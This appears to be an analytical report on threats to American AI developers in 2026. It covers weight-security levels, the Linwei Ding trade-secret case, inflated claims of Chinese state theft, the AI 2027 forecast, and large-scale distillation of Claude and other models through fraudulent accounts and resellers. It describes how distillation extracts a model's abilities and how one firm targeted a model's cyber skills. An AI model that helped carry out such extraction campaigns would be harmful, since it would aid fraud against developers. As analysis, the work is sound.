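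Expected loss is one way to decide when to stop spending on security. In the example, halving the risk again, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, would be worth $50 million a year. If that cost $80 million a year, the company should not spend it. But this method works only if the 2 per cent estimate is roughly right. If the true risk were 0.2 per cent, even the first halving would be worth only $10 million a year.

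A government could instead set the limit, as it does for nuclear plants. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. This would at least leave the decision to people who answer for both the danger and the cost. They would still need to judge which attackers are plausible, so any sensible plan requires some view of likelihood.

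Secrecy and restrictions also have drawbacks, which a planner focused only on the attacker may overlook. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' measures include strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, reviews of what employees publish and a ban on remote work outside approved places. These could slow research, drive good researchers away and make it harder for outsiders to find out about safety problems inside the company.

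Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND say that an organisation has to weigh these costs against a secret's value and potential for misuse. A company might choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its algorithmic secrets. It can also give employees software that lets them use the weights without copying them, which RAND thinks would greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with the riskiest models that companies use internally. The objection applies more strongly to someone who calls SL5 a requirement without saying what it would cost.

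Planning for elite spies can also distract a company from ordinary attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several security lapses at Anthropic in 2026. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Although none of these incidents is known to have exposed model weights, none seems to have required a state's resources. RAND's report mentions leaks of leading models from Meta and Mistral but attributes neither to a foreign state.

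RAND answers that the levels are cumulative. A company can't reach SL4 without the measures in the first three levels, and RAND generally advises it to get one level working well before investing in the next. That is a good defence of the framework, but a company could still neglect the advice. In the 2026 study, experts judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems and risks from former employees. An elaborate plan against a billion-dollar operation does little good if a company leaves these weaknesses open.

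### How an assumption becomes news

A list of attacks to plan for can turn into a claim about what is already happening when someone else summarizes it. For its 2024 report, RAND listed "potential attack vectors" and asked experts how feasible each one was. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarized the report in *Picking AI's Brain*, whose headline continues "Model weight theft is a new threat vector". A reader could easily conclude that thieves have started stealing weights in a new way.

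The summary says that attackers can use the 38 methods to reach and copy model weights. This is close to what RAND wrote, since hackers had already used the vast majority of the methods against real systems, though most of those systems did not store model weights. RAND had no direct example for a few methods and offered similar cases instead. The summary also says the methods could be used to steal training data, although RAND had limited its analysis to weights.

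A more careful headline would have been "RAND lists 38 ways someone might try to steal AI model weights". The first paragraph could have added that RAND did not estimate how often anyone tries. RAND could also have made the mistake less likely by stating beside its scores that they do not predict how many thefts will happen. It wrote that the methods "pose concrete risks", but explained what the scores measured in a separate box, which someone summarising the report could easily skip.

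## Warnings that China will steal frontier AI

American officials, analysts and forecasters have made stronger claims than RAND did. Some say that the Chinese government is already behind the theft of advanced AI, and in one well-known forecast, China copies a leading model's weights in 2027. Several of these claims rely on the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, so these warnings now have less support than when they were made.

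### What Linwei Ding took

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 to study and joined Google in 2019 to work on its data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes how he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them.

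The files described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its AI models. They covered the company's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The department's list of trade secrets does not include any model weights.

Accounts differ on how much he took. The Justice Department says more than 2,000 pages, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* says more than 500 files. Courthouse News reported that the government's total at the later hearing was 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The largest figure probably covers everything he moved, and the smaller ones only the material that contained trade secrets. Someone who wanted to make the theft sound worse could accurately quote the 14,000 pages.

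Around June 2022, while he was uploading files, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer at a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In a document quoted by Mint, Zhisuan wrote of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and that while he was in China an intern used his badge to make it look as though he was in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors charged him the following March.

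### What the jury and the judge decided

The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors had charged him with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secret.

The name "economic espionage" is misleading because a person can commit the offence without working for a foreign government. It consists of stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Before the trial, Ding argued that the charge couldn't apply to him because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected this argument because the law contains no such requirement. Prosecutors therefore didn't have to prove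 that Beijing had recruited Ding or even knew about him, and the guilty verdict, part of which the judge later overturned, didn't establish either point.

Prosecutors did have evidence that Ding hoped to work with the Chinese state. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, which encourages skilled people to come to China, and wrote that he wanted to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to "the international level". The Justice Department says he also intended to help two state-controlled organisations with a supercomputer and custom AI chips.

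Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence about state-controlled organisations came from September and October. At a hearing after the trial, Judge Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did that autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan since May 2022, and that downloading the files in December was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the December download was a theft.

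On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage and let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. In June Chhabria had written of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

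Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could find beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding wanted to help the Chinese government during the months when he was uploading files. That leaves open the possibility that he did. One of Ding's lawyers said that prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at the trial about what he intended in December. An intelligence analyst, who has to judge only what is likely, could reasonably conclude that by late 2023 Ding wanted state support for his company. There is much less reason to think the state sent him to take the files. But a government can benefit from theft it didn't order if it rewards people who bring it useful technology and doesn't ask where they got it.

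On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried up to ten years, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The fine was $25,000 according to Mint, but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, which could restore the espionage convictions.

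### Claims that the Chinese government was behind the theft

After the verdict, Roman Rozhavsky, who leads the FBI's counterintelligence division, accused Ding of "stealing trade secrets about Google's AI technology on behalf of China's government". "On behalf of" suggests that Ding was acting for the government, which the jury didn't have to decide. The same press release says that he stole "for the benefit of" China, which matched the verdict at the time. Rozhavsky therefore claimed more than the public evidence supported when he made the statement. The FBI may have had secret evidence that the state directed Ding, since agencies sometimes keep such evidence out of court to protect their sources, but outsiders have no way to know.

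A few days later, the Washington think tank FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) also described Ding as stealing "on behalf of the Chinese government". It appears to have taken the claim from the department's announcement, so it adds no evidence.

Chhabria had expressed doubts long before the trial. In April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, he said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved another country. That June, he said it "seems dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, Law360 reported. The April remark was only an impression, and Chhabria still let the charges go to trial. But if prosecutors pursue cases involving China more readily than others, counting prosecutions will exaggerate China's share of AI theft.

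An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, goes further than the FBI. It calls Chinese theft of American technology "a well-resourced national strategy directed from the highest levels" of the Communist Party and says that Ding's case and several huge thefts of personal data are part of the same pattern on different scales. One of those thefts, in 2015, exposed the security clearance files of more than 20 million federal employees.

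There is good evidence that China has run large espionage campaigns, but Ding's case is a poor example of one. The article's reasoning is circular, because it uses the strategy to explain what Ding did and then cites his case as evidence of the strategy. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the August ruling, which hardly fits a well-resourced national plan. The clearance files are also weak evidence of an interest in AI, because any foreign intelligence service in 2015 would have wanted to know who held American security clearances.

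It is hard to say what evidence would disprove this warning, because if a theft by a lone engineer with a start-up counts as part of the strategy, so would almost any theft by someone with ties to China. The article also recommends that companies move their communications to a single secure system, which the author's firm is building.

On 19 October 2026 the State Department made a more careful claim when it sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. It said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of American trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The claim does not implicate the Chinese government, and the surviving theft convictions support it, because Ding was acting as Zhisuan's chief executive while still uploading Google's files.

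The evidence against the other four companies is less clear. The department said that MiraclePlus, a start-up investor, had bought a stake in Zhisuan, and that the remaining three had links to MiraclePlus. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. An investment wouldn't establish that MiraclePlus knew about the theft.

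### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" theft by distillation. CNN's report on the advisory does not mention any copied weights. The claim that Chinese companies have collected outputs on a very large scale has some support outside government, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all described such campaigns against their models.

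The agencies also wrote that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' AI development. Scale and sophistication don't show this, because a company could collect millions of answers from an American model and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. Just Security argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model. The agencies may have secret evidence, so the claim is unverified but not necessarily inflated.

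The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, responded by threatening sanctions over "distillation attacks". In the strict sense these campaigns aren't cyberattacks, because they disrupt nothing.

On the same day, Google's threat-intelligence team published a report that did mention weights. The team wrote that hackers had targeted "proprietary AI models and source code", and it called AI assets, including model weights, "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft". According to CNN, the report refers to hackers with a range of motives and doesn't claim that any of them copied a frontier model's weights. Google sells security services and has a commercial interest in the subject, but its claim is modest. The claim would be less credible if investigations repeatedly found that hackers had reached the machines holding a model and ignored it.

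### A forecast of theft in 2027

The most specific warning comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026, China's intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. They think they can do it with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. Chinese leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. A summary on AI 2027's website places the theft in 2027, after China has fallen behind in software.

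The story is meant as a forecast. Its authors say their goal is "predictive accuracy", but they also call it "one of many possible futures". A scenario can be somebody's best guess even if it is unlikely to come true in full. If it contains ten important events, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent. A reader who hears that experts "predict" the theft could easily think it is much more certain than that.

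Some of the scenario's assumptions about 2026 were close. It gives China about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 14 per cent in the Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. It puts China's best models about six months behind, and the average lag since 2023 has been about seven months. It also has OpenBrain reaching RAND's SL3 by mid-2026, which is roughly where one writer placed the leading companies that year. These matches make the setting more believable, but they were fairly easy to guess in 2025 and don't show that China is planning a theft. The scenario's date for that plan has passed, and outsiders can't tell whether anything like it exists.

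AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolations, feedback from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. These exercises are a sensible way to find out what informed people think China would do, but they are weak evidence of what China intends.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, includes a very similar theft. In it, China has spies in every leading American developer, and its leaders order their hackers to steal the weights of OpenBrain's new model. The scenario reuses the companies and models of the earlier one, so it shouldn't count as an independent forecast.

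Unlike Gorelick's prediction of an attack "at some point," the forecast in *AI 2027* has a date. If 2027 ends without a reported state theft of a leading model's weights, the forecast will look worse. It won't be refuted, because a developer might detect a theft and keep it secret. The forecast could also be defended on the grounds that AI had advanced more slowly than the scenario assumed. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, but that the median estimates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* also says that events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower.

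An AI company that doubts the date could still use the scenario to plan for a patient intelligence service that has help from insiders and expects only one chance.

### Applying Kaufmann's tests

The table gives the type of each claim and applies Kaufmann's four signs of threat inflation to it: going beyond what disinterested experts find plausible, making worst-case claims about several unrelated issues, using a double standard for evidence, and reasoning in a circle.

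| Claim | Kind of claim | Signs of inflation | Result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and FDD: Ding stole on behalf of China's government | Past theft, state intent | Goes beyond the public evidence | Right about the theft, inflated about the state |
| The Cipher Brief: Ding's theft belongs to a national strategy | Past theft, state intent | Circular reasoning; collects unrelated alarming cases | Inflated in its use of Ding |
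| State Department: Zhisuan took part in or benefited from theft | Past theft | None visible | Passes for Zhisuan; MiraclePlus disputes its role |
| Three agencies: Chinese companies distil American models on a huge scale | Current activity | None visible | Passes as a claim about scale |
| Three agencies: distillation is the core of those companies' AI work | Cause of progress | Scale alone can't support it | Unverified |
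| Google: hackers target AI models, and weights are valuable to them | Capability and intent of various hackers | None visible | Passes as a claim about targeting |
| *AI 2027*: China steals a leading model's weights in 2027 | Prediction | None clear | Open until the end of 2027 |

"None visible" means that the public statements show no sign of inflation. This doesn't rule out inflation, because the agencies have published little about any evidence against their claims.

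The claims that hold up are about a particular company or something investigators can observe, such as a large number of requests to a model. The officials and writers who overreached had good evidence of a theft, but went beyond it by attributing the theft to the Chinese state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. The two are easy to confuse because the government has a lot of influence over companies.

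### What the public record shows about weights

None of these warnings names a frontier model whose weights a state has copied. They could have left out a public case, but officials arguing for sanctions and a think tank celebrating a conviction had good reason to mention a confirmed theft of weights if they could. The omission is therefore some evidence that no such case was widely known, and much weaker evidence that none had happened.

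In none of the public cases is the Chinese government known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. Ding took designs for chips and data centres, and the Chinese companies in the September advisory collected outputs. The hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 and the researchers who broke in three years later reached algorithmic secrets, but none of them is known to have worked for a state. RAND's two examples of leaked weights, from Meta and Mistral, are not known to have involved a foreign government.

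### People who dismiss the danger

China's government makes the most sweeping denial. In response to the October sanctions, its commerce ministry said that the country's achievements in AI have "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to the Associated Press. It credited long investment in research, independent innovation and open cooperation. Chinese companies have made advances of their own, and Ding's theft may have contributed little or nothing to them. But the ministry made a claim about the whole industry and gave no evidence for it. That claim goes as far beyond the public record as the FBI's claim that Ding acted for Beijing.

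China's embassy in Washington likewise called the American complaints about distillation a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry, CNN reports. The United States may well want to slow that industry, but that motive isn't evidence about whether Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to collect model outputs.

The Next Web is much more careful, but it also goes slightly beyond the evidence when it describes the case without the espionage charges as "serious but ordinary". That is a fair description of the law, but the secrets Ding took were just as valuable whoever he meant to help, and a theft for a private company could still help the Chinese state later.

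Ding's case shows that a theft can stay hidden from the public for a long time, which weakens another argument sceptics may make, that nobody has publicly caught a state with a frontier model's weights. He began uploading files in May 2022, and the public learned of it 22 months later, in March 2024, after Google had noticed and reported him. Ding was an engineer who used a notes application and had someone else scan his badge, and a trained spy would probably be harder to catch.

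Zhisuan's failure seems to fit Jon Lindsay's view that China struggles to use what it steals, but it is very weak evidence of what a state could do with stolen weights. Ding told investors that his company only had to copy and upgrade Google's platform, and his lawyers now say it is defunct. Zhisuan had little time to build anything, because it was founded only in 2023 and American prosecutors charged Ding early the next year. Ding had also taken designs, not a finished model.

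## Distillation and the meaning of "theft"

Most of the evidence that Chinese companies have taken something from American AI models concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. American officials often call this theft. There is good evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs on a huge scale, partly through fraudulent accounts, but much weaker evidence of how much they gained. "Theft" is only partly a fair word for what they did.

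### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, called the student, on answers from a more capable model, called the teacher. The developer writes many questions about something the student does badly, such as fixing software, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It usually throws out the worst answers and trains the student on the rest. Before training, the student might give the next word in one of the teacher's answers a 5 per cent chance. Training adjusts the student's weights slightly to raise that chance, and does the same for each of the other words in the answers. After many such adjustments, the student tends to answer similar questions the way the teacher would.

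Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case of distillation. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

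A teacher model can also help without supplying answers for the student to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that developers use stronger models to remove errors from training data and to grade a student's own attempts at hard problems. The reasoning a teacher writes out before it answers is especially useful for training, so many American developers hide it.

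The student model improves at the kinds of task the questions covered, but is unlikely to learn much about other subjects. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, code or training data, and its developer still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. Someone who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities at once, and the owner can't take them back. A distiller has to keep questioning the teacher and start again when a better one appears, and the teacher's owner can cut off access. But distillation requires no break-in, so the defences that protect weights do little to prevent it.

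### The accusations of 2026

The main American accusations appear in three documents. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three campaigns against its model Claude. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, sent government departments a memorandum that Asia Times quotes at length. The National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on 8 September (NSA, 2026). The table lists each document's claims separately. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write.

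| Document | Activity | Who did it | Role of the Chinese state | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Doesn't claim the state directed the campaigns | Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models |
| White House memo, April | Campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts | "Foreign entities, principally based in China" | Main finding names no government | Models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost |
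| Three agencies, September | Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | "Likely with Chinese government awareness" | Distillation is the core of the companies' development |

Anthropic's counts are the most precise because they come from its own records. The exchanges in its February total were split unevenly among three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total.

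The counts grew sharply during the year. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June the company told two senators about 28.8 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice, and better detection could explain part of the increase.

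Some of the exchanges may not have been for training. Anthropic says that in ten days Moonshot passed about 300,000 of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Moonshot's Kimi model had written them. Moonshot could have kept the answers as training data, but it could also have only been using a better model to please its customers.

Anthropic gives good reasons for naming the companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Together with the volume and repetitiveness of the requests, this switch is strong evidence of distillation, although an ordinary customer might also switch quickly. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic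 about the records.

The agencies' claim about the Chinese state is cautious. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the state could be aware of distillation without directing it. Khaleej Times reports that Chinese developers recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their outputs. If so, the government probably knows that companies collect outputs. In its published policies, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it does not tell anyone to distil American models.

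CNAS suggests that the campaigns were "possibly coordinated" because the three companies in Anthropic's report used similar methods. Anthropic offers a simpler explanation in the same report: Chinese developers buy access from commercial resellers. Companies that use the same kind of reseller would look alike even if they didn't coordinate.

### Whether distillation is the "critical core"

The scale and sophistication of the campaigns can't show that the agencies were right to call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, but there is some other evidence of how much it contributes.

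CNAS cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the data DeepSeek used for the stage of R1's training in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The research organisation Epoch AI put that data at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's estimate is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, 8 to 21 times as much, or roughly one order of magnitude.

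But the three companies did not take equal shares. Lambert's estimate implies about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If all the exchanges were of similar length, the three companies' shares would be:

| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
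| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |

CNAS's comparison therefore holds for MiniMax but not for DeepSeek, whose data it used as the yardstick. DeepSeek may have caught up since. According to Infobae, Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in fourteen days of July. At the same number of tokens per exchange, that would be more than 100 billion tokens. These figures also leave out anything DeepSeek collected from other American models.

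Evidence about what happens when companies lose access is more useful than a count of tokens. In November, Reuters reported that American safeguards had slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot. One person told the agency that Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late partly because distillation had become harder, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another said Moonshot had turned to Google and Meta models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil. The sources are unnamed, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame American safeguards. But the sources also conceded that the companies rely on distillation, which Moonshot had publicly denied for its Kimi K3 model.

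The same report suggests that chips matter at least as much. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. Limits on computing power do more to hold back pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities. He therefore expects safeguards to slow intermediate releases and chip limits to slow flagships. Z.AI only partly fits this pattern, since its flagship was late but it released the intermediate GLM-5.4 in November.

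An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The evidence supports the claim that distillation helps these companies considerably, especially in post-training. It doesn't establish that distillation is the core of their work, and a company that would lose six months without foreign chips evidently has more than one critical input. The agencies have a better point when they say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out the cost of data from malicious distillation. If so, the figure understates what the model cost to make, however much the data contributed.

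### Acting now or measuring first

CNAS argues that the government already knows enough to act. Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can distil the Chinese one, so a single campaign can help a whole industry. The American model's answers are also generated on American chips, which leaves China's own scarce chips free for other work. The Chinese army and security services also use Chinese models. CNAS cites a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan that has worked with a company on a system built on DeepSeek. Such military use is a reason to care how capable Chinese models are, but it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's capability came from distillation.

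The dangerous skills of the newest models are a more direct concern. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Z.AI first targeted the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but turned to an older model when the defences proved too difficult. If this is accurate, at least one developer wanted those skills, and good defences stopped it from getting them from Fable.

CNAS also says it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for the companies to keep distilling if they weren't benefiting from it. They probably are benefiting, but a company would also keep buying data that improved its model only slightly.

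CNAS itself provides much of the argument for measuring the effect of distillation first. A proper test would involve training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and comparing the results. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, but those may be the easiest skills to distil, or may simply be the ones Chinese companies have focused on.

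Without measuring how much time distillation saves Chinese developers, nobody can say what a crackdown would achieve. Suppose their models are seven months behind. Ending distillation would eventually leave them nine months behind if it saves them two months, or nineteen if it saves them twelve. A government might accept a serious quarrel with China to widen the gap by twelve months, but not by two.

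Some countermeasures also harm ordinary customers. The September advisory suggested that AI companies should subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. Chan told Associated Press (2026) that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Suppose 1,000 out of a million accounts are distilling, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of honest accounts. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about eleven honest customers would get worse answers for every distiller caught.

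Checking new customers' identities and sharing information between companies would be sensible even if distillation helped Chinese developers only a little. Imposing sanctions and secretly altering a model's answers need better evidence, because mistakes would harm other people.

### What China's government and scholars say

China's government has mostly replied with general denials. Its Washington embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China's progress reflected its own strength in science and technology, CNN reports. Neither reply explains the fraudulent accounts.

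Chinese officials were more specific in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, according to an American official quoted by Khaleej Times. They made no concrete commitments. Their distinction between the technique and its misuse is reasonable, and American developers make it too. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says AI companies routinely distil their own models.

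Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the American campaign as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation", driven by unease about China's open models. They may be right about the motive. Anthropic, for instance, uses its findings to argue for export controls it already supported. But this motive doesn't make the accusers' records inaccurate.

Other Chinese researchers worry about dependence. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, also at Fudan, as saying Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who used o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. These remarks support the view that distillation is common in China, but they are too general to show how much any one company gains from it.

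### Sanctions and laws up to December 2026

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House memo promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, which Lawfare found underwhelming. Soon afterwards, the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable warning other countries about distilled models, TechRadar reports.

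Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in a post that sanctions would be possible when distillation attacks "cross the line into IP theft". That wording implies that some distillation is not IP theft, though he didn't say how to tell the difference. CNN reported his threat together with the September advisory, but Khaleej Times dates the post to 23 July, so it was probably not a response to the advisory.

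The chip restrictions that took effect on 19 November require operators of certain data centres outside the United States to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. Guidance issued on 1 December gave some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell how much of the change came from the chip restrictions and how much from better defences against distillation.

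### One word for several wrongs

A company that breaks a supplier's terms of service has broken a contract, and if it opened accounts under false names, it has probably also committed fraud. Taking information is trade-secret theft only if the information was secret, and state espionage only if a state was involved. If writers call all of these "theft", readers can mistake evidence of one for evidence of another, as happened when people used "weapons of mass destruction" for both chemical and nuclear weapons.

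Kratsios's April memo described proxy accounts that extracted capabilities from models. Within hours, Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that foreigners were "cracking into the United States's networks" to extract the models themselves. In February, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic had mentioned only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

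CNAS uses the more precise term "adversarial distillation", but its definition covers unauthorised distillation for any organisation under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. A Chinese company that distilled Claude without permission would therefore qualify whether or not its government knew, while a French company that did the same would not.

The confusion also makes it harder to choose a response. An AI company can close accounts or sue over a broken contract. Prosecutors can charge people who steal trade secrets, and governments can retaliate against states that spy. A government that retaliates against China for something a private company did may punish the wrong party.

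Calling distillation "theft" can also lead people to underestimate the theft of weights. If a company announces that hackers have copied its weights, someone who has heard for a year that China is stealing American models may not realise that this is much worse.

The word "theft" does have some basis, though. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies it accused got that access through fraudulent accounts. Lying to obtain something the owner refuses to sell is worse than breaking the terms of service. American trade-secret law also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. An ordinary answer would be hard to call a secret when a company sells similar answers to millions of people, but the reasoning that developers deliberately hide is a better candidate. Reuters' statement that distillation "is not illegal" is true of the technique but leaves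 open whether these companies broke the law.

"Fraud" describes how these companies got access better than "theft" does, and is hardly a milder accusation. "Theft of hidden reasoning" may also be fair where a company tricked a model into revealing it. "China stole American AI models" is unfair because it gets both the culprit and the loss wrong. "Theft" is also a poor description of what the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers did when they trained Qwen on o1's answers. They may have broken OpenAI's terms, but they published a paper describing exactly what they had done.
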